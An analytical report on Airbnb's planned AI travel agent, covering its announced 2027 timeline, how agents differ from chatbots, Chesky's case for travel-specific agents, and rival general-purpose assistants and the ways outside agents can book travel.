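# Airbnb's planned AI travel agent

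## What Airbnb announced in November 2026

Airbnb is an American company whose website and app let people rent out homes to travellers. On 5 November 2026, alongside its third-quarter results, it announced that it is developing an AI travel agent, a program built on a language model that can search and make bookings as well as answer questions. The public cannot use the agent yet, so everything known about it comes from what Airbnb says it intends to build.

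The most definite part of the plan is its date, with Airbnb planning to start offering the agent to guests in the first half of 2027, according to *Airbnb三季度营收49亿美元同比增19%，新增120亿美元回购授权* (2026) on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. *Airbnb colhe alta da demanda e lucra US$ 1,9 bilhão* (2026), from the Brazilian trade publication Hotelier News, gives the same period. Starting to offer the agent is a smaller commitment than launching it for everyone. Airbnb could meet it by giving the agent to a small share of guests in one country on 30 June, and it released its AI search in much the same way.

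Airbnb's broader plan for the agent has no date. Moon (2026), in *Airbnb is threatening to launch an AI travel agent next year*, reported for the technology site Engadget that the agent will "eventually" be able to help plan a whole trip. Theodore Slate, in *Airbnb*, an article for the trade site Tourism Review, describes one tool for search, comparison and booking that could also help with changes, payment problems, refunds and rebookings. Slate does not distinguish the features guests will get at launch from those that may come years later. Begeek's *Face aux IA généralistes, Airbnb veut imposer son propre assistant de voyage* (2026) also describes an agent that helps before, during and after a booking, through a visual interface of maps, photos and itineraries.

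Neither Slate nor 凤凰网 gives a country, a price or the name of the underlying language model. It is also unclear which bookings the agent will be able to complete. It might pay for a stay once the guest agrees, or only prepare a booking page for the guest to confirm. It might handle only homes at first, or hotel rooms and hire cars too.

Some coverage got the timing wrong. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Airbnb Plans Its Own AI Travel Agent, but Not Until 2027* (2026), a short item for investors, puts the launch "more than a year out" and warns that bookings could drift to rivals in the meantime. The launch window runs from 1 January 2027, 57 days after the announcement, to 30 June, less than eight months after it. Bookings could still drift in that time, but the shorter wait weakens the argument considerably. The summary attached to Slate's article says the launch will be in spring, which is more specific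 than anything in the article itself.

The planned date could slip. Airbnb's fall product release, published five weeks before the announcement, includes the usual American legal notice about forward-looking statements. The notice lists Airbnb's ability to deploy AI technologies and to launch products on the timelines it expects among the things that could turn out differently (Airbnb, 2026).

### How Airbnb works and earns

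Owners and tenants, whom Airbnb calls hosts, list their homes on its site with photos, a price and a calendar. Guests book and pay through Airbnb, which keeps a fee and passes the rest to the host. Gross booking value is the total that guests pay for bookings made in a period, and Airbnb's revenue is the part it keeps.

In its first-quarter 2026 shareholder letter, Airbnb (2026) reported gross booking value of $29.2 billion and revenue of $2.7 billion, or about 9% of booking value. For the third quarter, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Airbnb Q3 2026* (2026) gives $27.7 billion and $4.87 billion, or nearly 18%. Airbnb's fee did not double in six months. Neither percentage alone measures the fee, because Airbnb records the value of a booking when the guest makes it and the revenue when the stay begins. A summer holiday booked in February therefore adds to booking value in winter and to revenue in summer.

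Airbnb told shareholders in its letter for the last quarter of 2025 that homes were still the core of its business. But an agent for whole trips needs more than homes to sell, and the company has spent two years adding other offerings. In May 2025 it launched Airbnb Services, which include private chefs who cook at the rented home, and Airbnb Experiences, which are activities with local hosts. That August its chief executive, Brian Chesky, told analysts that he was building a platform of homes, services, experiences and hotels, and that Airbnb would keep launching new businesses on top of it (Fortune, 2025).

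The next large addition came on 20 May 2026, when Airbnb (2026) introduced car rentals, grocery delivery, airport pick-ups and boutique hotels. The announcement on its American news site, Airbnb's *2026 Summer Release* (2026), also features Experiences tied to the football World Cup. Another regional version, Airbnb's *2026 May Release* (2026), lists the new services and hotels as available in selected countries that day, and car rentals, a new homepage and a shared itinerary as coming later in the year.

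Airbnb expanded its services again in its fall release on 30 September. It added meal delivery in some European cities, laundry in some American ones, and cot, pushchair and high chair hire in more than 60 US cities from November. Outside companies provide some of these services, with Rinse handling the laundry and BabyQuip the baby gear.

Flights were not among the additions Airbnb highlighted in 2026. Many travellers settle their flights first because these fix the dates and often the budget. If Airbnb wants its agent to plan a whole trip, it will have to sell flights, send guests elsewhere for them, or plan around a ticket the guest has already bought. Neither Slate nor 凤凰网 addressed this in its report on the announcement.

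### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that answers mainly in text within a conversation. If someone asks one for a quiet flat in Lisbon for four people, it will describe some neighbourhoods, perhaps with a few names, and the person must then look up the flats and book one. The answer comes from a language model, which is software that has learned to write from very large amounts of text.

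An agent has the same kind of model inside, but its developers also connect the model to tools. For a travel company these could include the search system, the calendars of the listings and the payment system. The process runs in a loop:

1. The traveller states a goal, such as a week in Lisbon in May for under €1,500.
2. The model produces a request in a fixed format, for instance a search for two-bedroom homes between two dates.
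3. Ordinary software runs the request and feeds the results back to the model.
4. The model produces either another request, perhaps for a cheaper week, or a reply to the traveller.

The loop continues until the task is complete or the agent needs a decision from the person. It lets an agent plan, because each step can depend on the result of the last one. If no home fits the budget in the first week of May, the agent can try the second week without being asked.

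An agent's mistakes also do more harm than a chatbot's. An agent that gets a cancellation rule wrong may cancel the booking, not just misinform the customer. Developers can limit the damage by making the agent stop for approval before it spends money or gives up a reservation. Airbnb's plan, as reported so far, does not specify how often its agent will stop or for which actions, though this will greatly affect how much of the work it takes over.

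The term "travel agent" causes some confusion, partly because it is also the old name for a person who books holidays for others. Airbnb also already runs a customer service tool, the support assistant, which MediaPost describes as a custom AI agent that the company trained on millions of its own support conversations. According to Airbnb's May release, the assistant has the details of a guest's trip and shows interactive cards in the chat that the guest can use to solve a problem on the spot. The planned travel agent is a separate product, although the refunds and rebookings that Slate mentions are typical support work. Slate does not explain how the two will work together.

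### The plan from 2023 to 2026

Chesky, who co-founded Airbnb, has talked about something like this agent for three years. He called an AI travel agent the "Holy Grail" in a November 2023 interview with Fortune (2023). He described an agent that would not only ask where and when a customer wants to travel, but also learn who the customer is and match that person to a trip. On 14 November, the week after the interview, Airbnb announced its first acquisition as a public company, the start-up GamePlanner.AI, for a reported $200 million. The 12-person start-up had kept its work secret, and outsiders knew little beyond Airbnb's description of its expertise as AI, design and community. Slate's account of the 2026 announcement does not mention GamePlanner.AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the planned agent comes from that purchase.

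In August 2025 Chesky told analysts that he wanted to turn Airbnb into an "AI-first application". He expected apps built around AI to become dominant quickly and, as Fortune (2025) reported, said Airbnb was not one of them. Airbnb would start with customer service and then move on to travel planning. Its support assistant was already running by then, but travel planning was still only an intention.

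In January 2026 Airbnb hired Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had led generative AI at Meta, as its technology chief. By February the company had publicly begun work on trip planning. Hospitality Today's *Airbnb tests AI search for bookings* (2026) reported on 16 February that a small group of users was testing an AI search tool. They could ask it about properties and destinations in ordinary language, according to Hospitality Today's *Airbnb plans AI-native overhaul of search and support*. Around the same time Chesky presented the support assistant as the start of something bigger. MediaPost quotes him on an "AI-native experience" in which the app "doesn't just search for you", but knows the guest and helps plan the entire trip. He had said something similar in 2023.

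The search tool took most of the year to reach the general public. In *Airbnb’s natural language search is already live in the US* (2026), a post on a trade blog for property managers, Lamba found it working for at least some American users five days before the May release, with AI-written summaries on the listings. But PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026) reported on 20 August that Airbnb was still testing it. Both reports could be accurate if Lamba saw a wider test in May.

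In September, the travel trade publication Skift reported that Chesky had committed to launching the agent in 2027. On September 30, Airbnb released AI search as a regular feature, starting in the United States. In November, Airbnb narrowed the agent's launch window to one half of 2027 and presented the plan to shareholders with its quarterly figures.

Chesky's aim of building software that knows the traveller barely changed between 2023 and 2026, although the name for it went from travel agent to AI-first application to AI-native experience and back to agent. The product took shape late, with no launch date until the last of those three years.

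Airbnb took at least seven months to go from the first small test of its search tool to the American release, and that tool does one part of what the agent would have to do. The agent's release window ends less than eight months after its announcement. That date could still be realistic, because Airbnb may well have been working on the agent long before November and can build on the search tool. But the search tool's history makes a limited first release, probably in the United States, more likely than a worldwide one.

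### What guests can use now

The new features in Airbnb's September release each do one job when the guest asks for it. Airbnb put them under the heading "Better AI-powered trip planning" and wrote of bringing AI into every step of a trip, so a quick reader could have mistaken them for the planning agent, which had not yet arrived.

| Feature | What it does for the guest | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI search | Finds homes, experiences and services from a spoken or typed description | Released 30 September 2026, US first |
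| AI filters | Turns a typed keyword into matching filters | Released 30 September 2026, US first |
| AI listing descriptions | Add a short text on a home's main features to the search results | Released 30 September 2026, US first |
| AI comparison | Sets saved homes side by side, with summaries | Released 30 September 2026, US first |
| Support assistant, by chat | Answers questions and solves booking problems in more than 50 languages | In use |
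| Support assistant, by phone | Gives spoken answers | Promised in May for later in 2026 |
| Travel agent | Searches, compares and books, and may help with changes and refunds | To start reaching guests in the first half of 2027 |
| Help with planning whole trips | Not described in detail | "Eventually" |

These tools are narrow. For example, a guest who types "baby" gets the filters for cots, playgrounds and children's books and toys without scrolling through the full list, but still has to read the listings, check the dates and pay. AI search covers more, since a single description can bring up a home, an activity and a service together, but it also only returns results. None of the four search and comparison features is an agent by the definitions above, because none carries a task from one step to the next.

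TechRadar's *Airbnb’s latest update brings AI search, easier property comparisons, and more services*, published on 15 October, noted that Airbnb had added AI to its existing app without introducing a new interface or new visuals. By contrast, the company plans to give the agent a screen that changes with each request.

Airbnb also promised AI tools for hosts later in the autumn. One will recommend a price range and, once the host accepts it, adjust the nightly price to daily supply and demand. Another will summarise a host's earnings and suggest what to do about them. Other Airbnb software will therefore help manage the prices and calendars of homes the agent searches.

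## Airbnb's case for an agent made only for travel

Brian Chesky does not believe that people will use one AI agent for everything. Begeek reported that, on the November 2026 call with analysts, he described Meta's personal agent Muse and a rival from the start-up Instinct as good for simple errands, such as booking a table or an appointment, but not for organising a trip. A year earlier, in Airbnb's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he summed up Airbnb's theory of AI in travel as "specialization will win".

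He supports that theory with three claims. First, text chat is a poor fit for travel because people choose where to stay by looking. Second, homes are not interchangeable, so Airbnb should not become a source of data for other companies' agents. Third, Airbnb can handle problems after a booking, such as date changes, refunds and safety issues.

None of these claims requires Airbnb to have a better language model than its rivals. Chesky told analysts in 2025 that Airbnb can use the same leading models as everyone else through APIs, which let one company's software use another's. Companies would therefore compete on what they build around the models. Ali (2026) wrote in Skift's *Why Chesky Is Building His AI Lab Outside Airbnb* that Chesky has repeatedly promised investors that Airbnb won't train models or make large purchases of AI chips. Meta, by comparison, has a capital budget of at least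 $125 billion for 2026. The AI lab Chesky plans to launch will be outside Airbnb.

Airbnb still adapts models to its own work. In *Airbnb embraces a paradox*, Lichtenberg (2025) described 13 specialised models behind the support assistant. Begeek reports that Airbnb will draw on nearly 20 years of connecting hosts and guests to train the travel agent. The promise to investors probably rules out building a large model from scratch but leaves Airbnb free to adjust an existing one.

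Renting a model puts Airbnb level with its competitors at best. Google and OpenAI sell access to their models and also run their own agents, so they could raise Airbnb's costs or give their own agents a new model first. Depending on companies that want the same customers matters little if Chesky is right that the models will not determine which company wins, but it is a risk if he is wrong.

### Choosing by looking

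Airbnb cites figures about its own users in its case against text. More than 75% of travellers use its maps when choosing a place to stay, more than 90% look through several photos, and 70% read reviews before booking, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Airbnb accélère sa croissance et renforce ses investissements dans l’IA* (2026).

A guest can read that a flat is ten minutes from the beach, but a map also shows the main road in between. Photos show details a guest might never think to ask about, such as whether the second bedroom has a window. People also change their minds as they look. Someone who asked for a modern flat may see an old house with a courtyard and want that instead, but a chatbot that only answers the original request would never suggest it.

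The figures are weaker evidence about agents. Airbnb's app puts photos at the top of every listing and offers a map with the search results, so nearly everyone who uses it comes across both. A figure above 90% partly measures that layout. The figures don't include anyone choosing between the app and an agent that had already narrowed 300 homes down to four. Such a person might study the photos of all four, or might glance at one and book. The figures also depend on who counts as a traveller, since people who complete a booking have usually looked more carefully than people who open the app and leave.

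Airbnb's own AI features could change these habits. On its second-quarter call, Airbnb (2026) told investors that it had introduced AI-written highlights of review comments on a home's location and amenities. If guests start reading the highlights instead of the reviews, the 70% figure will fall, even though they will care about other people's opinions as much as before.

The history of Airbnb's maps also complicates the argument. Chesky said on the 2025 call that many people had found too little context on the company's map and left for Google or Apple Maps, and that some never came back. Airbnb then added landmarks, public transport, restaurants, and satellite and street views. This is good evidence that travellers want a map, but some of them went to a general technology company for a better one, and Google now has an AI assistant as well.

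### Six friends, two budgets and one city

Airbnb plans to address the limits of text with a generative interface, a screen that the software assembles for each request. Begeek reports that the agent will draw on hundreds of specialised parts, such as maps, calendars and comparison tables. Users will be able to refine a request without starting a new search, according to Le Monde Informatique.

Airbnb has not shown the product, so the example below uses invented homes and prices. Six friends want to spend four nights in Valencia, from Thursday to Monday, on one of two weekends in May 2027. Three can pay up to €60 a night each, and the other three up to €110. They would like to share a home but would accept two flats close together.

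A text chatbot with access to a search tool could do much of this well. It could work out that the group can spend at most €360 a night if everyone pays the same, because three of them cannot pay more than €60 each, or up to €510 if the better-off friends pay more. It would then describe a few homes, with a paragraph and a link for each.

When the friends reply, one asks how far the house is from the beach, and another asks what it would cost a week later. Each answer adds a block of text below the last. To compare homes, the friends must scroll up or open the links in separate tabs, where they soon do most of their planning.

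A generative interface would handle the same request in five steps:

1. The model turns the message into a structured request with a city, six guests, two possible weekends, two price limits and a preference for one address. If something important is unclear, such as whether the better-off friends are willing to pay more for the same house, it asks.
2. Ordinary search software queries Airbnb's inventory, meaning everything it has for sale. It looks for homes for six at up to €510 a night on each weekend, and for pairs of flats for three within a short walk of each other.
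3. The model picks components that suit the decision. Here it might choose a map, a set of photos, a calendar with both weekends and a table of costs per person. Its output is a short list of parts and the homes that belong in each.
4. The app draws those parts and fills them with live prices, photos and availability from Airbnb's database.
5. The friends tap the screen or speak. The app can handle a simple change by itself, such as hiding one weekend. A request for "somewhere quieter" goes back to the model, which searches again and rearranges the screen.

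The cost table for the friends might look like this:

| Invented option | First weekend, per night | Second weekend, per night | Fit with the two budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bedroom flat | €350 | €350 | Works on both weekends, at about €58 each |
| Four-bedroom house near the beach | €480 | €540 | Works on the first weekend if three friends pay €60 and three pay €100 |
| Two flats on the same street | €170 and €320 | €180 and €345 | Works on the first weekend; on the second, the dearer flat costs €115 each |

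A chatbot could also print this table, but in the generative interface a friend could tap the house to find it on the map, or move a slider to change how the group splits the rent and see at once which homes that rules out.

In the fourth step, the app copies prices straight from the database, which also avoids the mistakes a chatbot can make when it writes out prices in its answer. But the model can still misinterpret the request. It might average the two budgets to €85 and present the beach house as affordable at €80 each, which is €20 more than half the group can pay. The friends might take longer to notice this error in a table than in a paragraph that explains the calculation.

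Personalisation could also cause a problem for groups. Chesky told analysts in 2025 that he wanted no two people to see the same text on a listing. This would help someone travelling alone, who could read about the desk and wifi instead of the cot. But if the six friends each open the beach house on their own phones, they could end up comparing different descriptions of it, one about the large kitchen and another about the quiet street.

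Chesky says a plain chatbot misses parts of planning, including deciding with companions. Begeek's account of the agent does not mention a shared screen or a way to vote, which the six friends would need, though Airbnb did promise a shared itinerary in its May release.

### What general assistants can already show

Google researchers tested a more ambitious kind of generative interface in 2025. Their model wrote the code for a whole page for each request, instead of choosing from ready-made parts. Human raters strongly preferred these pages to ordinary text answers to the same requests. They liked pages built by human experts best, but the generated pages were comparable in roughly half of cases.

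The comparison left out speed, although the system sometimes took a minute or more to produce a page. That would be a serious drawback for people who want to browse homes quickly. The researchers also measured which pages people preferred, but a traveller may like a page without choosing a better home from it.

Airbnb's approach should be faster and break less often, because its model only has to choose and arrange components that designers have already built and tested. It is also somewhat less flexible. If Airbnb's designers have not made a component for splitting rent unevenly, the agent will have to explain the split to the six friends in text.

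Google's experiment supports Chesky's view that text alone is a poor way to present many answers, but not his view that a travel company has to solve the problem. Google began offering generated layouts in its Gemini assistant in November 2025, and one of its examples was a holiday itinerary. A month earlier, OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to other companies' interactive apps, so travel companies could put maps and listings inside the conversation. Chesky's criticism applies to chatbots that reply only in text, but the leading general assistants are no longer limited to text.

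Airbnb's advantage is therefore narrower than it appears from the usage figures. The company can design components around the decisions its guests make and connect them directly to its own calendars and prices. A general assistant would need Airbnb's permission to make that connection properly, so Chesky's views on sharing data are important to the argument.

### Why Airbnb does not want to be a data source

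Chesky often points out that Airbnb mostly has no SKUs, the stock codes that shops give to identical goods. Two standard double rooms in the same hotel are close to identical, and several websites may sell them, so an agent can look for the lowest price. Each home is different, with its own stairs, neighbours and host. Lichtenberg reported that Chesky told analysts in August 2025 he did not expect people simply to have an agent book their Airbnb, "because we're not a commodity".

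He also worries that Airbnb could become what he calls a "data layer", a company that supplies listings for another company's product. If a general-purpose agent showed the six friends a list of Valencia homes sorted by price, they might never see the courtyard or read about the host, and the cheapest home would have an undeserved advantage. Hosts would have less reason to spend money on a better kitchen. The friends might also start to think of the agent as the place to find holiday homes, and forget that the listings came from Airbnb.

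Airbnb has turned down distribution for this reason. Chesky told analysts in November 2025 that the company had stayed out of Google's hotel search because of how Google would have presented the homes. Airbnb was also not among ChatGPT's first travel apps that autumn. Chesky called the idea a great concept but thought the integration was not ready. He first wanted it to include what guests need, which is an Airbnb account, personalised results and a way to message hosts.

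The argument from uniqueness has a weakness, because Chesky also said on the same call that Airbnb's one-of-a-kind homes would probably make AI more helpful to it than to other travel platforms. That is reasonable, since a language model can read thousands of unusual descriptions and match them to an unusual request. But another company's model could do the same if it had the same descriptions, photos and reviews. Unusual homes are hard for any agent to choose between, so the advantage of Airbnb's agent would come from its access to the data.

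Some of Airbnb's data would be hard for an outsider to copy, such as where a guest has stayed before and what hosts thought of them. A general-purpose agent may know other useful things, such as when all six friends are free, if they have given it access to their calendars. Airbnb's data is probably more useful for choosing the home and the general-purpose agent's for choosing the weekend, so neither is clearly better for planning a trip.

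A unique home may not be exclusive to Airbnb either. Some owners list the same property on Booking.com or Vrbo, and an agent that searches all three can compare the total price. The problem is greater for hotels. Chesky said in 2025 that independent hotels would love "another channel to list on", which implies that they already sell elsewhere. By mid-2026 Airbnb had added thousands of these hotels.

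Hotels and hire cars weaken the claim that Airbnb does not sell commodities. To plan a whole trip, the agent needs one-night hotel stays near airports, hire cars and eventually flights, all of which travellers often compare on price. As Airbnb adds these to its range, an outside agent can easily handle more of what it sells.

Chesky's best reply is that even ordinary rooms need to be matched to the right guest. He told analysts that a home usually suits groups, families and longer stays, while a hotel often suits someone on a last-minute business trip for one night. An agent that understood the purpose of a trip could put hotels first for the business traveller and leave them out for a group of six friends. Airbnb has a lot of experience with that choice, though a general-purpose agent could probably learn a rule this simple too.

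### How closed the plan really is

Right after his remark about commodities, Chesky said outside agents could be a very interesting source of "lead generation" for Airbnb, which makes the remark less hostile to them. In that arrangement, a general assistant would suggest a home and send the traveller to Airbnb, which would take the booking and keep the relationship with the guest.

By November 2025 he said Airbnb was "not at all opposed" to working with chatbots, on certain conditions. If Airbnb were a launch partner, it would want a well-developed custom integration. It would not accept being shown as a commodity or used as a data layer, and people would have to understand what was different about its homes. So his objection is to the terms of a partnership, and those can change if enough travellers start their search in an assistant.

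Le Monde Informatique reported that in November 2026 Chesky also spoke of using APIs and interoperability protocols to connect different services. An agent protocol is a shared technical standard that lets an agent query or buy from another company's system. Without one, engineers have to build a separate connection for each pair of companies.

Such connections could let Airbnb's agent query an airline for flights, or let an outside agent query Airbnb for homes. Le Monde Informatique reports Chesky's remark as part of Airbnb's plan to offer more services, which suggests that he mainly had the first in mind. Access to airlines would help with the lack of flights. In the Valencia example, the agent might find that flights for the second weekend cost €90 less per person. Over four nights, each friend would save €22.50 a night, enough to change which home they should book.

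But airlines and car hire companies have the same reasons as Airbnb to be cautious. If Airbnb's agent lists five flights by price, the airlines merely supply its data. They may ask for conditions like Chesky's, including their own branding and customer accounts, and control over how their seats appear. Airbnb's plan to handle whole trips depends on other companies accepting a role that Airbnb has been reluctant to accept.

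### After the booking

The agent should also help after a guest has paid. Begeek lists changes, refunds, rebookings and access to safety support at any hour. In 2025, Chesky illustrated for analysts how hard such help can be by describing a guest locked out of a home in a small foreign town, with a first-time host who speaks another language.

Airbnb has an advantage here because it runs the systems that a solution would have to use. It has the booking record, processes the payment and carries the messages between guest and host. It also verifies identities, and Chesky put the number verified at 200 million. A general-purpose agent could write the host a polite message in the right language for the locked-out guest, but it could not look up whether the host had answered other guests that day, move the guest to another home at Airbnb's expense or return the money.

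Even a simple cancellation requires the agent to check several details. Under a rule that Airbnb described in November 2025, guests can cancel for free within 24 hours of booking if they booked more than seven days before check-in. Suppose one of the six friends books the beach house at 10 a.m. on a Monday, 10 days before the Thursday they arrive, and the group changes its mind at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The agent can cancel for free once it has checked the booking time and arrival date. Two hours later, whether the group could still cancel for free would depend on the host's cancellation policy. Airbnb has all these details in one place and can act on them.

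By November 2025, guests could already cancel or change the dates of a reservation in their chat with Airbnb's support assistant. PYMNTS reported in August 2026 that Airbnb also uses AI to flag risky bookings. This would be harder for an outside agent that sees only one traveller's information, because warning signs may appear only across many bookings and accounts.

All this gives people a good reason to book through Airbnb, but a weaker reason to plan with its agent. The six friends could choose their house with ChatGPT's help, book it on Airbnb and get the same support afterwards. Planning and booking in one place would have a real benefit if Airbnb's agent remembered why the friends chose the house, so that it could find a similar one if the host cancelled.

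Airbnb also controls only its own bookings. If the friends' flight is cancelled and they will arrive a day late, the agent can warn the host and ask about a later check-in, but only the airline can give them new seats. A personal agent with access to their email might see the airline's notice first and look for another flight, but it would then have to contact Airbnb about the house. The two agents would need to work together, or the friends would have to pass information between them.

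For safety problems, the AI agent's main job may be to transfer the guest to a person quickly. Chesky said in 2025 that customer service was harder for AI than travel search because the stakes are higher, and that the software must pass a trust or safety incident to a human agent. A guest who arrives to find a broken lock or a stranger in the house needs someone who can call the host, judge the danger and approve another place to stay that night.

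## The case for booking through general-purpose assistants

A trip has to fit around work, school terms, money and other people, and most of the information about these is in the traveller's calendar, email and bank statements. A general-purpose agent that can already read those records needs fewer instructions than a travel company's agent. It can also buy each part of the trip from whichever company has the best offer.

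In an invented example, a woman in Chicago gets an email inviting her to her cousin's wedding in Porto on a Saturday in June 2027. Her assistant finds the date and address in the invitation, and sees in her calendar that she works until the Wednesday afternoon before the wedding and has a meeting the following Tuesday morning. Old receipts show that she usually pays about $170 a night and always checks a bag. The assistant looks for flights from Wednesday evening to Monday, with the bag included in the price, and for four nights near the church. It finds a hotel for $680, at $170 a night, and an Airbnb flat for $710, at $150 a night plus a $110 cleaning fee. It suggests the hotel, and she only has to approve it.

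Airbnb's agent could match part of this. She could tell it the date and address in one sentence, so an assistant that already knows about the wedding saves her little effort. The assistant's ability to compare places to stay is a bigger advantage, because an agent that searches only Airbnb's inventory would miss any hotel that Airbnb doesn't list. She would also have to buy her flight elsewhere, unless Airbnb adds flights by then.

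A general assistant can also keep working after the booking. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus*, reports that OpenAI's Dots agents can watch web pages for schedule changes and falling prices. If the airline delayed the flight to Porto by six hours, such an agent could notice and warn the hotel about the late arrival.

The argument's last step is that travel companies will have to cooperate. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, including those who use it only for things like recipes or homework. If even a small share of these users choose hotels there, a hotel that refuses to appear will lose guests to nearby hotels that do. Each hotel then has a reason to join, even if hotels as a group would rather stay out. This reasoning is strong for ordinary rooms and plane seats, but weaker for Airbnb's homes,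 which Chesky says are not a commodity.

### What the assistants offer now

OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026, at first only for subscribers to its Pro plan. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the release was limited because Dots use a lot of computing power and because a small release would help OpenAI and its users learn what people do with them. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, presents this as a move against Meta's rival agent.

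Each Dot has its own virtual computer and uses earlier ChatGPT conversations to remember the user's preferences, according to Сизов. It can work with more than 10,000 plugins, which connect it to other services, including Gmail and the restaurant booking service OpenTable. For the Porto trip, it could find the hotel's confirmation in Gmail and book a table for the evening before the wedding. The user can watch its tasks and stop any of them. OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses, so they could write to a hotel directly.

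OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes five everyday jobs for a Dot, such as questioning a higher internet bill or asking for a refund on a TV that has become cheaper. None of them involves a trip, which gives some support to Chesky's view that such agents suit simple errands, though a company's examples are a poor guide to what its software can do. One job is close to what Airbnb does: the Dot watches several websites for flats to rent that match a budget and preferences.

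Meta's agent, Muse, also appeared in September. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is fast growth, but an account takes only a few minutes to set up and doesn't show that someone will book a holiday through Muse. Сизов lists Muse and Instinct, the start-up agent that Chesky mentioned alongside it, among the popular assistants that OpenAI was responding to with Dots.

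Google has the longest record in travel of these companies. For years, its flight and hotel searches have compared prices from many sellers and sent customers to the seller to pay. In November 2025, Google announced that it was working with companies including Booking.com, Expedia and Marriott to let people complete flight and hotel bookings inside AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. The planned feature would have Google handle bookings with these companies instead of sending customers to their sites.

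### What OpenAI gained from Odessia

Five days after Airbnb announced its agent, OpenAI moved further into travel. On 10 November 2026, Francis Davidson said that OpenAI had acquired his start-up Odessia, which ran an AI travel agent. Nichols (2026) reported the deal in *OpenAI acquires Sonder co-founder’s new travel tech company Odessia* for the Canadian technology site BetaKit. Davidson previously co-founded Sonder, which rented out upmarket city flats for short stays and went bankrupt in November 2025.

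OpenAI has confirmed less than Davidson announced. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI купує Odessia*, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that Davidson had joined the company. Сизов thinks the deal may be closer to a hire than a purchase. Neither side disclosed the terms. Odessia's service has closed, and OpenAI has not announced a travel product to replace it. The spokesperson said only that travel is one of the subjects people often ask ChatGPT about.

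Odessia's agent was meant to plan and book a trip with several stops in a single conversation. 張 (2026) reports in *AI巨頭跨足旅遊業！OpenAI收購Sonder創辦人旗下新創Odessia* that the nine-person company held a travel agency licence from IATA, the airlines' trade association, so it could process orders itself instead of passing customers to another site. If OpenAI acquired the company along with its licence, it may be able to sell tickets in its own name sooner, but if it only hired Davidson, it gained his knowledge of the business and would have to arrange everything else, including any licence it needs.

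Reports of Odessia's size differ. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 收購 Odessia 拓展旅遊 AI 版圖 線上旅遊股受震盪*, writes that it planned trips worth more than $60 million for tens of thousands of early users. 張 gives the same figure as an annual rate, which would make the actual total much lower, and adds that it is the value of trips planned, not Odessia's revenue. Some of those users may never have booked. Even the higher figure is tiny compared with Airbnb's bookings, which were about $60 million every five hours in the third quarter of 2026.

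Travel companies' shares still fell on the day of the announcement. Expedia's dropped by as much as 5%, Booking Holdings' by up to 3% and Airbnb's by about 3.5%, according to 林. A company that had planned so few trips could hardly have taken that much business from them. Investors were more likely worried that OpenAI, which had been sending customers to travel companies, might begin to sell travel itself, though one day's share prices are weak evidence that it will.

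### Three ways an outside agent can book

An agent can book a room without any agreement with the hotel, by operating the hotel's website as a person would. OpenAI added a way to pay for such purchases on 13 November 2026, when it launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains how it works. For the hotel in Porto, a booking would go roughly like this:

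1. The traveller adds a bank card to the wallet once and asks her Dot to book the room.
2. The Dot opens the hotel's website on its virtual computer. If the site needs an account, the Dot can sign in through a password manager.
3. It enters the dates, picks the room and goes on to the payment page.
4. The traveller checks the room and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with her face or fingerprint.
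5. The wallet pays with a token, a substitute code that hides the real card number from the agent, and produces a record of the purchase.

The hotel receives the money and has to look after the guest, just as if she had filled in the form herself. She keeps her card's rewards and its protection in eligible disputes. That protection may not help much if the Dot picked the wrong weekend and she approved it without noticing, because the hotel would have supplied what she ordered.

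OpenAI wants to remove some of these approvals later. It expects people to set spending limits, categories or time periods in advance and let the agent buy within them. For now, every wallet purchase requires a security check. The wallet was first available to Pro subscribers in the US, and Ortiz reports that American Plus subscribers got it on 2 December. A Plus subscriber in Lisbon can have a Dot but can't yet pay with the wallet.

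This route can reach a small guesthouse whose owner has never heard of AI agents, but only if the site doesn't block the agent. OpenAI asks businesses to check that they aren't blocking agents by accident, and to adjust their payment and fraud systems to recognise real purchases by agents.

In the second route, the travel company builds a small version of its service as an app inside ChatGPT or another chatbot. The traveller connects the app and asks for a hotel, and the chatbot passes the request to the app, which returns rooms with prices and a booking button. She usually pays on the travel company's own site or app, and the company handles any changes.

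The Icelandic travel technology company Dohop sells this arrangement to airlines. Its ChatGPT plugin, launched on 24 November 2026, shows direct flights and journeys that combine several airlines. Dohop (2026) told the press that airlines already connected to it can reach people searching in ChatGPT while keeping the booking, and sales of extras, in their own direct channel. For the airline, the case for cooperation is that it gains a new place to find customers and keeps its relationship with them, though Dohop profits from the cooperation it promotes.

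A general-purpose assistant may not use the travel apps a user has connected, which is the weak point in booking this way. Skift tested the Booking.com, Expedia and Viator apps in July 2026 for *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026). Even after testers had connected the apps, ChatGPT repeatedly ignored them or at first answered that it could not use them. Each app worked after more prompting, but an ordinary user who got that first answer would probably have given up. Anthropic's Claude used its travel apps with little trouble, so the fault was not common to all chatbots. OpenAI has released new models since the test, so ChatGPT may now behave differently.

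The third route is an agent protocol, which needs no screen. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic published in November 2024. A hotel booking by protocol could run as follows:

1. The hotel's system gives the agent a list of the requests it accepts, such as searching for a room, holding it or cancelling it, and the information that each request needs.
2. The agent sends the dates, the number of guests and the price limit in that format.
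3. The system returns the available rooms, with prices and cancellation rules as separate pieces of data.
4. The agent shows the traveller a choice, in whatever form it likes, and asks for her approval.
5. The agent sends the order with a payment token, and the hotel charges the card and returns a confirmation number.

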